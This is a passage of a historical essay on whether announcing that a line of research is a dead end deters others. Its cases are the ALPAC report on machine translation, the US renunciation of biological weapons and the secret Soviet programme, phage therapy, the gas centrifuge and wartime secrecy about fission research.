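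According to Hutchins (1996), the ALPAC report ended substantial US government funding for machine translation for some 20 years and convinced both scientists and the general public that the field was hopeless. For years afterwards, interest in machine translation was "almost shameful", a milder form of the reputation trap seen in cold fusion. Researchers in the neighbouring field of information retrieval lost interest in computational linguistics as a whole.

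As with *Perceptrons*, some of the work ended before the ALPAC report appeared. Projects at the University of Washington and the University of Michigan ended in 1962, and Harvard's ended in 1964. Georgetown University, whose system the committee singled out for criticism, had received no funding since 1963. Two members of the committee were former machine translation researchers who had become disillusioned, so the report partly reflected a loss of faith that had already happened. Other projects continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975.

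The US Air Force kept using machine translation, even though the committee had questioned why the Air Force paid more for machine-assisted translations than better human ones would have cost. In 1970 the Air Force replaced its old system with Systran, which Peter Toma, formerly of the Georgetown project, had developed (Hutchins, 2001, *Machine translation over fifty years*).

### Why other countries continued

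ALPAC had considered only the needs of Americans who wanted to read Russian. Canada had two official languages and not enough translators, and the European Community had to publish documents in the languages of all its members. Hutchins describes what happened there and elsewhere:

- A group in Grenoble, founded in 1960, went on translating Russian mathematics and physics into French, and later influenced projects around the world.
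- Researchers in Saarbrücken, Germany, began experiments in 1967, the year after the report.
- A project in Montreal started in 1970 and produced Météo, which began translating weather forecasts from English into French in 1976.
- The European Commission bought an English–French version of Systran in 1976.
- Soviet linguists continued with theoretical work, and most of Japan's large computer companies developed translation software in the 1980s.

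These groups could accept all of ALPAC's findings about quality and still continue, because a rough translation was worth more to them. A verdict that a line of research is "not worth it" only applies to people with similar needs and costs. The Montreal project also avoided much of the difficulty by translating weather forecasts, which have a small vocabulary and simple grammar. Its later attempt to translate aviation manuals failed.

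It is hard to say whether ALPAC delayed good machine translation. An IBM group in New York made the breakthrough in the late 1980s, when it abandoned linguistic rules and calculated from examples how likely one word was to correspond to another. Almost half of the phrases it translated either matched a human translator's version or were acceptable alternatives. That was 23 years after ALPAC, but the group relied on a large collection of Canadian parliamentary debates in English and French, and on statistical methods that had recently succeeded in speech recognition. It isn't obvious that more money for the rule-based projects of the 1960s would have led to this sooner.

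The third premise of the deterrence argument, that groups stay away long enough to matter, therefore holds fairly well within the United States, where most researchers stayed out of both fields for 15 to 20 years. It holds much less well worldwide, because work continued elsewhere throughout. A delay of several years might still be valuable to someone who wants time to prepare for a discovery, but nobody could have known in advance how long either delay would last.

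### Whether belief or money did the deterring

Lost funding is hard to separate from deterrence because funders act on beliefs too. Denicoff said Rosenblatt had failed to raise large sums because he wasn't offering a large practical benefit. Funding was also tightening for reasons unrelated to neural networks. Growth in US science funding slowed from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget required research to have direct military relevance. A colleague said at a 1971 tribute to Rosenblatt that his grants had "melted like summer snow".

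Still, some researchers lost only their funding or only their confidence. Widrow lost confidence in multilayer networks while he had other productive work to do, and he stopped working on them completely. Rosenblatt lost most of his funding but not his confidence, and he continued with a smaller project until he died. Toma left Georgetown but kept working on machine translation, and he eventually sold a translation system to the Air Force. In these few cases, researchers who lost funding continued on a smaller scale or elsewhere, while the one who lost confidence stopped.

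Cutting funding can quickly affect many researchers, because only a few officials need to be persuaded. ALPAC's few members advised the three agencies that were paying for most of the American work, and researchers who disagreed with its conclusions had few other places to apply. Perceptron researchers faced a similar problem. ARPA's favoured centres at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford controlled much of the access to computers, so a group without ARPA's support was short of computers as well as money for salaries.

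However, the effect is limited to research that the funder supports. ALPAC had no influence over research budgets in Montreal or Grenoble, and even at the University of Texas the work stopped only temporarily. Three years after the Texas project ended, the German company Siemens paid to restart it, and the resulting German–English system went on sale at the end of the 1980s.

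## Abandoned and banned weapons: how rivals read a withdrawal

Researchers in Montreal and Grenoble could disagree with ALPAC about the value of machine translation, but they had no reason to think the committee was lying. Governments are more suspicious when a military rival gives up a weapon. In 1969 the United States renounced biological weapons, arguing in part that they had little military use. The Soviet Union later signed a treaty banning them while secretly building the largest biological weapons programme in the world.

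### What the United States announced

President Richard Nixon announced the decision on 25 November 1969. He also backed the principles of a British draft treaty against biological warfare and promised to ask the Senate to approve the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of chemical and biological weapons in war (Nixon, 1969). According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US documents, Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had asked for a review of the chemical and biological programmes that April, partly because he expected criticism of them.

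*Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts one official reason for the withdrawal, which was that biological weapons were unpredictable. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) quotes another, that they "lacked military usefulness". The country had worked on these weapons for 25 years, so giving these reasons was close to publicizing a dead end.

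A Soviet analyst had reason to doubt the announcement, however. The American programme had only just begun to succeed, so it was an odd time to abandon it. The United States also kept its research on defences against biological attack, which outsiders can't easily tell from work on weapons. Even an analyst who believed the announcement might conclude only that a country with thousands of nuclear weapons could manage without biological ones.

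On the day of his speech, Nixon also issued a secret order ending the offensive programme, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). Historians can now compare the two, but Soviet leaders could not unless their spies obtained a copy of the order.

### What the Soviet Union did

The Soviet programme dated from 1928 and was in poor shape by the late 1960s. Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics in favour of the false theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, which left Soviet biology far behind the West. Some officials in the Ministry of Defence complained that the programme wasn't solving problems, and thought that nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Zilinskas suggests that the American decision may have strengthened their case. If so, the announcement persuaded some Soviet officials, or at least gave them an argument against the programme.

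In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) dates the approval of a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme to the end of 1971, while Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons and took effect in 1975. The enlarged programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities. Many belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that secretly answered to the military.

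Zilinskas gives much of the credit for the expansion to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body. Ovchinnikov wanted the country to catch up in genetic engineering and reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971 about its military uses. He is said to have remarked, though the story is possibly apocryphal, that the Central Committee would refuse to fund ten drugs but would fully support one weapon. Several former weapons scientists said that Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in biological weapons and saw them as a way to gain influence and money for science.

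The new techniques also gave Soviet advocates a way round the American verdict, which concerned the weapons of the 1960s. Aleksandr Baev, a colleague of Ovchinnikov's, later recalled a paper in *Nature* that had alerted him to coming advances in genetics. It appeared on 22 November 1969, three days before Nixon's announcement.

Other factors also favoured a Soviet expansion. The General Staff thought that the United States was ahead in overall military strength, and Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969. Soviet commanders habitually copied new Western technology. The programme already had institutes and a powerful champion in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran it, and a large civilian industry could provide cover. Nearly all of this would have been true even if Nixon had said nothing. The American withdrawal did not stop the Soviet expansion, but there is little reason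 to think that it caused the expansion.

### Whether Soviet leaders believed it

The fullest history of the programme is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. It draws on interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, Central Committee papers, and declassified American and British documents, according to CISSM, a University of Maryland research centre. But the Central Committee papers that researchers obtained in 2006 date from 1986 to 1992, and the documents from around 1971 are still secret. Most of the scientists who talked had worked in Biopreparat and were never cleared to know how the leadership made its decisions.

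All of the scientists interviewed had attended briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, said that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Some found this a crude appeal to patriotism. Zilinskas is sure that senior intelligence officials had enough information to know the American programme had ended, but they may not have passed that information on. Military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities, which helped generals get money for their projects.

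Smirnov probably argued that the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the work to companies and universities, which is very hard to disprove. Soviet officials could also find apparent support for this claim in print. In 1970 a US Army journal ran a speculative article about future biological weapons, and in the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have signalled official approval. Leitenberg notes that Soviet intelligence found no American offensive programme in the two decades after 1971, but someone convinced that the work was well hidden would expect the search to fail.

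US agencies fed Moscow false reports until mid-1971 that the American biological weapons programme was continuing. A 2012 book suggests that these reports may have enlarged the Soviet anthrax effort (Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012), although Leitenberg concluded in 2014 that they did not influence the Soviet decision to violate the convention.

If the Soviet leaders sincerely thought Nixon was lying, the deterrence argument failed at its first premise, because they did not believe the report. It would be more troubling if they believed him and expanded their program anyway. In Zilinskas's reconstruction of the military case, biological weapons that no major adversary knew about, or could defend against, would give the Soviet Union an advantage in a war. An American exit strengthens that case. Krieger's drug companies faced a similar incentive when a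 competitor dropped out and left them the market.

The evidence doesn't settle which of these happened. Probably people in Moscow believed different things, and those who knew the truth had little to gain by correcting the others.

### What makes a withdrawal credible

A government can announce that it has ended a weapons program whether or not it has. If governments that have stopped and governments that are secretly continuing are equally likely to make this announcement, then by Bayes' rule it should not change a rival's estimate of whether the program has ended. Actions are more informative when a cheating government would find them harder to take, or would lose more by taking them, than an honest one would.

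Suppose a rival begins with an even chance that a withdrawal is real. With invented but plausible probabilities, its belief might develop like this:

| What the government does | Chance if it has stopped | Chance if it is cheating | Rival's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces that it has stopped | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Destroys its stocks in public | 90% | 45% | 67% |
| Admits inspectors to any site at short notice | 80% | 5% | 97% |

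Destroying stocks is only moderately convincing because a government can make more while its scientists still know how. Most of the reassurance in this example comes from inspection, provided that inspectors can choose where to go.

After announcing its withdrawal, the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, with American and foreign reporters watching, and began turning weapons sites into cancer laboratories. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a delegation to see the sites. Conversion had hardly begun, so the visitors saw a building much as the army had left it, and Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. Even a thorough tour of a known site could not have settled the suspicion that the work had moved elsewhere.

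The Soviet Union gave up much less when it renounced biological weapons. The British draft of the convention had included on-site verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both, so Moscow could sign without opening its laboratories to inspectors. The programme continued in secret until the director of one of its institutes defected to Britain in 1989. For well over a decade, anyone counting declared programmes would have recorded the Soviet Union as having no biological weapons.

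Even a sincere promise to abandon a weapon can fail if leaders don't control the people doing the work. Soviet military officials regularly lied to the Politburo about the country's biological weapons programme. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and promised to abolish it. He apparently expected a decree to be enough, but the officials responsible kept their jobs.

Later events suggest how much access matters. American and European programmes paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities to civilian use, and foreign staff could go inside. Leitenberg accepts that those sites were then doing legitimate work. Russia had also agreed in September 1992 to open its military laboratories, but its negotiators stalled until the talks collapsed in 1996. When Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014, three of those laboratories were still closed to outsiders,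 and he said nobody outside could know whether they had stopped working on weapons.

Even the most thorough inspectors can establish only that work has ended, not why, but the deterrence argument depends on others concluding that the work is not worth doing.

### States that did follow

The Soviet case is famous because the deception was so large. In other cases, one state's withdrawal led another to follow, though the clearest examples concern nuclear weapons. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced deep cuts in US short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts eight days later, although neither side had agreed to inspections. Argentina and Brazil jointly renounced nuclear weapons in 1990 and set up an agency the following year to inspect each other's facilities.

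These governments were willing to give something up because the other side was doing so too, which left each with less to fear. None had decided that nuclear weapons didn't work. A withdrawal can therefore lead a rival to stop without persuading it that the line of work is a dead end, as long as fear of the country that withdrew was a large part of the rival's motive.

That may explain why the KGB kept telling Soviet scientists that the Americans were continuing. If the scientists had believed Nixon, some might have asked why they were still needed.

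Britain ended its biological weapons programme without an announcement, probably in the late 1950s, and the United States continued its own for about ten more years. The record after 1969 is mixed. After the Biological Weapons Convention, the number of countries that the US government suspected of having offensive programmes rose to 10 by 1989 and 13 by 2001. It later fell by almost a third, and Bain and Cirincione (2006) wrote that there were fewer state programmes than 15 years earlier.

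These figures are estimates about secret work, and some of the decline reflects the US government's growing doubts about its earlier judgements. Countries also stopped for reasons other than the American example. Iraq did so after military defeat and years of intrusive UN inspections. Most states that could have built biological weapons apparently never tried, but it is impossible to say how many of them the renunciation influenced.

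### When bans and warnings attract interest

Two stories about biological weapons suggest that official disapproval can attract newcomers, contrary to the fourth premise of the deterrence argument. The evidence is much better for one than for the other.

Shiro Ishii, an army doctor, led Unit 731, the Japanese organization that experimented on prisoners and attacked Chinese cities with disease during the 1930s and 1940s. TheCollector's *Unit 731* says that the Geneva Protocol inspired Ishii, who reasoned that weapons so widely feared and opposed must be effective. Pacific Atrocities Education's *Imperial Japan's Chemical Warfare Development Program* gives a similar account.

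The dates fit. Governments signed the protocol in June 1925, and Ishii was calling for a Japanese programme by 1927, according to the *Shirō Ishii* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. The protocol also left room for such a programme, because it restricted the use of these weapons in war but not their acquisition or stockpiling (Zanders 2025, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*).

Still, these are popular accounts of one man's private reasoning. A proposal that Ishii wrote in the 1920s would be good evidence, but anything he said after the war would be much weaker, because he probably exaggerated his foreign travels to mislead investigators. He also argued to his superiors that biological weapons were cheaper than conventional forces. Even if he did cite the protocol, he may have been using it to sell an idea he already had.

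The evidence about al-Qaeda is far stronger. On 15 April 1999, its deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote in a memo to its military chief, Mohammed Atef, that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly worrying in public about how simple they were to make from easily available materials.

Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, found the memo after buying two used computers in Kabul in late 2001. The seller said they came from Atef's office, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. In Cullison's account, as summarized by ArtsJournal (2004), a thief took them from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the city fell, and al-Zawahiri had been the main user of the desktop computer. The memo was private, and its writer, who helped start a small weapons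 programme the next month, had no obvious reason to invent this explanation for a colleague.

U.S. officials did warn the public about chemical and biological weapons. In November 1997 Defense Secretary William Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television to represent anthrax and greatly exaggerated what that amount could do to Washington. The 9/11 Commission recorded that President Clinton's speeches also emphasized the danger of these weapons in the hands of non-state groups. Clinton told the commission that he had deliberately said little about Osama bin Laden, to avoid giving him unnecessary publicity, but he did not show the same restraint about the weapons.

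Al-Zawahiri may have overstated how much the warnings mattered. Harmouch (2026) attributes al-Qaeda's work to a long-standing ambition to acquire weapons of mass destruction, which bin Laden called a religious duty. Harvard's Belfer Center suggests that al-Qaeda's leaders wanted a biological weapon in case they couldn't get a nuclear one. Both explanations are compatible with the memo, because people who already wanted to kill on a large scale could still have learned from their enemies which weapon to try.

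By al-Zawahiri's account, he was attracted to the weapons because he heard they were easy to make. In terms of the decision rule, the warnings lowered his estimate of the effort required. An announcement of failure would normally raise that estimate, so the memo is good evidence against careless warnings but little evidence about whether a publicized dead end attracts anyone. Other militant groups heard the same warnings, and those that ignored them had no reason to record that.

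The warnings also made the work sound easier than it was. Al-Qaeda initially budgeted only $2,000 to $4,000, and after several months al-Zawahiri considered the effort a waste. He didn't give up, and a presidential commission reported in 2005 that the programme had got further than American analysts had thought before the war in Afghanistan. But in February 2002, after US forces had examined more than 110 sites there, their commander said they had found no evidence that al-Qaeda had made a chemical or biological weapon.

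## Return to rejected ideas: phage therapy and the gas centrifuge

A report of failure might attract people to a line of research by driving away competitors, which is the idea behind contrarian entry. But it doesn't make the work sound easy, whereas the warnings that interested al-Qaeda in biological weapons did.

### What a deserted field offers

Scientists usually credit a discovery to whoever makes it first, a custom known as the priority rule. Strevens (2003) points out in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* that everyone else working towards the same goal gets no credit, however close they were. A researcher who wants credit therefore has to consider the number of rivals as well as the promise of the work.

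Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, compares choosing a method to buying a lottery ticket. If everyone using a method is equally likely to be the one who succeeds with it, each person's chance of the prize is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. Researchers should switch if the other method would give them a better chance, counting themselves among its users.

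Suppose 40 groups want the same prize. Method A has a 60 per cent chance of success and B has a 20 per cent chance. With 30 groups on A and ten on B, every group has a 2 per cent chance of the prize, and nobody gains by switching. Then a failed experiment cuts B's chance to 5 per cent. The ten groups on B now have a 0.5 per cent chance each, so they start leaving for A. Each departure improves the odds for the groups that remain on B, and the switching stops when three are left. Those three have a chance of about 1.7 per cent each, slightly better than the 1.6 per cent for each group on A.

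If all ten groups had left B, the first to return would have had a 5 per cent chance, more than three times its chance on A. The report would have had to cut B's chance below 1.5 per cent to keep everyone away. In this model, a discouraging report can drive most groups out of a field, but driving out all of them is much harder.

The example assumes that one group could do as well with method B as ten could. Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass of people, where someone who switches alone may gain nothing. Several people then have to switch together, which is easier if the head of a large laboratory can take everyone along. A publicized dead end should therefore be more likely to deter research that needs many people than research that one small group can do.

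Rubin and Schneider argue in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* that formal models of the priority rule omit important aspects of how scientists assign credit. Stigma is one complication, since a researcher who succeeded at cold fusion might have struggled to get anyone to look at the data.

People also stay with unpopular ideas for reasons other than credit, such as loyalty or perseverance. Kitcher gives the example of Alexander du Toit, one of the few geologists who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysical calculations seemed to show that no force could move a continent. Du Toit may simply have thought the theory was right, in which case his work was not an example of contrarian entry.

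### Phage therapy and the review of 1934

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage multiplies inside a bacterium, and the new phages burst out and infect other bacteria of the same kind. Félix d'Hérelle, a microbiologist at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, described phages in 1917 and used them to treat children with dysentery in 1919. By the 1930s, several large American drug companies were making phage products.

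Many of these products were poor. Each phage attacks only certain bacteria, so a treatment could fail because it contained the wrong phages. According to *Phage treatment of human infections* (Abedon, Kuhl and colleagues, 2011), d'Hérelle reported that some commercial products contained no detectable active phages.

In 1934 Monroe Eaton and Stanhope Bayne-Jones published a critical review of phage therapy for the American Medical Association. They spent a year examining more than 100 studies and found consistent, convincing evidence of benefit only in bladder infections and localized staphylococcal infections. Abedon, Danis-Wlodarczyk and Alves (2021), in *Phage Therapy in the 21st Century*, interpret this as a "qualified yes" on whether the therapy worked. A second review, published in the association's journal in 1941, was more negative.

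Abedon, Kuhl and colleagues think both reviews did lasting damage to American opinion of phage therapy, though they are sympathetic to the treatment and suspect the second review was biased. But many people continued to work on it. A New York group led by MacNeal eventually reported on 500 patients with staphylococci in their blood. Kos, a medical student in Nebraska, still described phage therapy as "fast becoming important" in a 1937 thesis, *The Bacteriophage*. During the war, the US National Research Council sponsored animal experiments after British medical journals discussed the Soviet army's use of phages. In one experiment, 46 of 64 infected mice survived with phage treatment, compared with 3 of 84 that received no effective phages.

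### Whether antibiotics caused the decline

The usual explanation for the decline of phage therapy is that antibiotics were better. The best evidence for this comes from typhoid, which the first antibiotics didn't treat. Doctors in Los Angeles treated typhoid patients with phages from 1936 to 1949, and a team in Quebec reported that one of its mixtures cut the death rate from 20 to 2 per cent. Reports of this work seem to have stopped once doctors had chloramphenicol, an antibiotic that did work against typhoid. They had kept using phages for about 15 years despite the 1934 review, and gave them up when they had something more convenient.

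The timing is less clear for other infections. *An Alternative Cure* (Myelnikov, 2018) dates the decline of phage therapy in most Western countries to the Second World War, shortly before penicillin became widely available. Antibacterial drugs could still have caused the decline, because doctors had been using an earlier type, sulfa drugs, since the mid-1930s.

In *An Early History of Phage Therapy in the United States*, Aswani and Shukla blame disappointing results as well as antibiotics for phage therapy's decline in the United States, and consider the early American rejection "perhaps appropriate". In *The Cold War and Phage Therapy*, Summers (2024) adds that Americans associated phages with Soviet science and socialized medicine, and were hostile to both.

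The Soviet Union had mass-produced antibiotics by 1950 but kept using phage therapy, so antibiotics alone didn't have to end its use. But interest fell there too. A multi-volume Soviet history of wartime medicine called phage treatment of dysentery disappointing and rated sulfa drugs and penicillin far more highly. Antibiotics were probably the main cause of the decline in both countries, and the American reviews made it larger in the United States. In the decision rule, antibiotics raised the value of the best alternative to phage therapy.

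### Why work continued in Georgia

D'Hérelle had already taken his expertise to the Soviet Union when the 1934 review appeared. After a dispute at Yale over money and the direction of his research, he made two long visits to Tbilisi, in Soviet Georgia, between 1933 and 1935. His host was Giorgi Eliava, a microbiologist who had worked with him in Paris and was raising money for a phage institute. The Soviet authorities executed Eliava in 1937, but construction continued because they had already approved the building and spent much of the money. Staff moved in two years later, and the institute was soon making phages for dysentery and wounds.

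Soviet scientists also had doubts. One paediatrician told a health ministry council in 1939 about "a whole crate of bacteriophage from Ukraine" that had not worked. But foreign criticism lost most of its influence after the war, when the authorities treated admiration for Western science as almost a crime. In 1949 a ministry official scolded the Tbilisi institute for crediting d'Hérelle, instead of a Soviet scientist, with discovering phages.

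Myelnikov thinks the persistence of the institute's scientists mattered as much as this isolation. Elena Makashvili, Eliava's former assistant, ran the phage department. She admitted that phages had limitations in treating dysentery and presented these as a reason for more research. The institute eventually employed about 1,200 people and sent most of its output to the Soviet military.

D'Hérelle's move was literally displacement, but most of this work continued where people were already doing it. In France, d'Hérelle's former company sold phages until 1978, and the Pasteur Institute made them until the 1990s. Polish doctors treated thousands of patients. The idea that the West abandoned phage therapy is therefore mostly true of English-speaking countries.

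### The revival and the trials of 2025 and 2026

Smith and Huggins revived interest in phage therapy among English-speaking scientists with experiments in the 1980s. The field gained momentum in the 1990s, as antibiotic resistance worsened and Western researchers got access to Soviet and Polish work. Two of the new American companies, Intralytix and Exponential Biotherapies, first targeted bacteria that resisted the antibiotic vancomycin.

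It is still uncertain how well phage therapy works. Abedon, Danis-Wlodarczyk and Alves assessed 84 clinical reports published between 2000 and 2021. Fourteen found little or no benefit. In another 35 the patients improved, but there wasn't enough evidence that phages were responsible, often because the patients were also taking antibiotics. The remaining 35 gave some evidence that phages had helped, but only two of these were randomized, double-blind trials.

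Kim, Bollyky and Sacher (2025) describe encouraging results from compassionate use, in which doctors give an unapproved treatment to patients with few other options. Several new trials may provide more rigorous evidence. Infection Control Today's *Global $17 Million Trial to Evaluate Phage Therapy for Drug-Resistant Recurrent UTIs* (2026) reports on a trial of personalized phages for urinary infections that involves researchers from 13 countries. According to The Biotech Times' *SNIPR enrolls first Phase 2 patient in CRISPR phage trial* (2026), the company SNIPR announced in September 2026 that it had enrolled the first of 66 patients planned across ten sites in a phase II trial against *E. coli* in the blood.

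Phase III trials are also under way. However, *Phage Therapy Advances Into Phase 3 Trials as Access Barriers Persist* (Parkinson, 2026) reports that few patients can get the treatment, because it is hard to match phages to infections, manufacture them and satisfy regulators. Doctors in the 1930s would have recognized the first two problems.

### The gas centrifuge

Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that most reactors and uranium bombs rely on. A gas centrifuge raises that share, or enriches the uranium, by spinning it as a gas. The American bomb programme initially preferred centrifuges. In 1941 it gave them nearly four times as much money as it gave gaseous diffusion, a rival method that uses porous barriers. It concentrated all the centrifuge work in Jesse Beams's laboratory at the University of Virginia.

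The US Army dropped its support for Beams's gas centrifuge in January 1944. The Nuclear Museum says the machine needed huge amounts of energy and soon broke down. Reed's *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project* gives a more favourable account based on Army documents. By early 1944, engineers had tested a full-scale prototype at close to production speed, and pilot machines had enriched uranium about as well as theory predicted. Both accounts could be right, since a machine can enrich uranium well and still be too unreliable for a factory.

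The Manhattan Project needed methods that would be ready soon, so its decision to reject the gas centrifuge was weak evidence about what centrifuges could do with another five years of work. But after the war, Americans generally thought centrifuges weren't worth the effort. They already had working gaseous diffusion plants, so they had little reason to check whether that was true.

The 1944 decision was secret, so it wasn't a publicized dead end at the time. It could hardly have deterred foreign scientists, and it mainly deterred research in the country that made it. In the Soviet Union, captured German and Austrian scientists, including Gernot Zippe, developed a reliable centrifuge in the early 1950s. *Who Invented the Centrifuge?* (Broad, 2004) describes gradual progress without any single breakthrough.

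In a 2012 article, *The End of Manhattan*, the nuclear proliferation specialist R. Scott Kemp found that the engineering solutions behind the Soviet centrifuge design all predated the Manhattan Project, and that most dated from around 1900 (summarized and quoted at length in the historian Alex Wellerstein's 2012 blog post, *Zippe's Centrifuges*). If Kemp is right, the Americans abandoned a workable idea because one laboratory had not found the right design, and they had no second team that might have found it.

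American spies later learned of the Soviet progress, which suggested that centrifuges might compete with gaseous diffusion after all. *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp 2009) recounts the American side. The Soviet authorities released Zippe in 1956, and he began promoting centrifuges in Western Europe and the United States. In 1958 and 1959 he demonstrated his design at Beams's university. The Americans had a good centrifuge about 14 years after giving up on theirs, while Soviet researchers had needed only about half as long.

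In 1960 the US government tried to make centrifuge research secret again. But the main advances had come from foreigners working abroad, so the new rules restricted American researchers more than European ones. The National Security Archive notes that governments also reached an understanding about secrecy that year, but the understanding did not stop A. Q. Khan from stealing the technology, which spread to Pakistan and later Iran. By Kemp's count in 2012, at least 20 countries had built or acquired centrifuge technology.

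### Three causes of return

A new tool can revive a rejected idea, as a method for training multilayer networks did for neural networks in the 1980s. New tools were less important for phage therapy and the gas centrifuge. Genome sequencing has helped phage researchers since about 2000, but the revival had already begun by then, and according to Kemp the centrifuge required no new technology.

Phage therapy came back mainly because doctors needed an alternative to antibiotics, which had become less effective by the 1990s. Phage therapy itself had not improved much, but a patient with an untreatable infection has little to lose from an uncertain treatment. Need also helps explain the spread of centrifuges. The United States already had diffusion plants, but a country starting from nothing would prefer a method that doesn't require a massive investment.

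The third cause is that some groups never heard the verdict or weren't persuaded by it. Work on both ideas therefore continued, and people who returned to them didn't have to start where the Americans had left off. Western doctors could learn from decades of practice in Georgia and Poland, and Zippe brought the Americans a working design. So an abandoned field can recover much faster than its last domestic publications suggest. Whoever announces a dead end has almost no control over any of these causes.

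A taste for contrarian work doesn't seem to have done much to bring researchers back to phage therapy. *Translating phage therapy into the clinic* recounts that Western doctors neglected it for roughly 50 years. For most of that time, an ambitious American could have had the field almost to themselves. If the lack of rivals had attracted researchers, they should have arrived in the 1950s, but they came when antibiotics were failing. Until then, antibiotics had probably reduced the rewards of the work, because a new cure for infections that penicillin already cured would have earned little recognition.

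The centrifuge is an even weaker example, because the prisoners who worked on it couldn't easily choose a neglected subject to gain credit. Google's cold fusion programme comes closer, because the programme's founder suspected that scientists had rejected the idea too quickly. But his suspicion was about whether the rejection was justified, and he might have had it even if the field had been crowded.

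People returned to both phage therapy and the gas centrifuge. By contrast, nobody took up polywater again after 1974, even though the field was empty. Kitcher's model predicts that too, because having no rivals is no advantage when the chance of success is zero.

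## Withheld results, planted failures and silence in weapons research

The Americans who dropped the gas centrifuge in 1944 honestly thought it wasn't worth the effort. In other weapons research, one side knew more than its rival and kept quiet or lied. Historians now have records from both sides for several of these cases, so they can compare what one side hid with what the other believed.

### The attempt to keep fission secret

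Early in 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, began asking colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission. If a uranium nucleus released enough neutrons when it split, they could split other nuclei and start a chain reaction. Szilard feared that governments like Germany's might use such a reaction to build bombs.

According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, the plan nearly worked. By early April, Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University had asked a journal to hold back the group's papers, another group in Washington had promised to cooperate, and two leading British physicists had offered their support. The main obstacle was Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris.

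Joliot decided to publish, and his team's refusal was enough to defeat the plan. He disliked secrecy on principle, and his team doubted that every laboratory would keep to such an agreement. They also needed recognition to raise money for nuclear power. An American news release had wrongly reported that scientists in Washington had already announced one of the French findings, so the secret seemed to be out. On 22 April *Nature* published the team's estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed.

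The physicists tried again in June 1940, as Germany was overrunning France. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled what Americans published on the subject, with no help from the government. It came too late to stop one revealing paper by Berkeley researchers who had not noticed its connection with fission.

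### Fermi's graphite and Bothe's

The physicists had already withheld a measurement of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were heavy water, which was extremely scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon that industry already made by the ton. In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the group, eventually took Szilard's side.

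In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested German graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that carbon was hardly usable. German physicists turned to heavy water but never got enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist in the German project, blamed Bothe's experiment in a 1967 interview. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor research in several countries, still treats Bothe's result as an error that seemed to rule graphite out.

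On this account, American silence left a mistaken dead end uncorrected for the rest of the war. The historian Mark Walker had earlier criticised those who accepted Heisenberg's claims too readily. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) recalculated the wartime measurements, translated the relevant German reports and rejected most of the story.

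Both teams had measured how far neutrons travelled through graphite and worked out the absorption from that. The calculation required a value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, and the published value they used was nearly a fifth too low. This made their absorption figures too high. In the table, absorption is in millibarns, and a lower number is better for a moderator:

| Material | Wartime figure | Corrected figure |
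|---|---|---|
| German graphite that Bothe tested | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Ordinary American graphite | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Graphite made for the first American reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon, according to Bothe | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Pure carbon, according to Fermi in 1940 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Bothe was wrong about pure carbon, but his graphite was worse than any that Fermi considered, mainly because it contained more boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. Fermi's figure of 3.0 was nearly right by luck, because experimental errors had made it too low. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9.

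Boron was difficult to detect. Bothe burned some graphite and tested the ash for impurities, and Fermi did the same within two weeks. Both found that the ash absorbed less than half as much as they had expected. Szilard suspected that boron had escaped during the burning, but a physicist at the company that had analysed the graphite dismissed the idea. In Germany, Wilhelm Hanle suspected the same, and in April 1941 he reported that Bothe's graphite contained boron, possibly enough to explain its high absorption.

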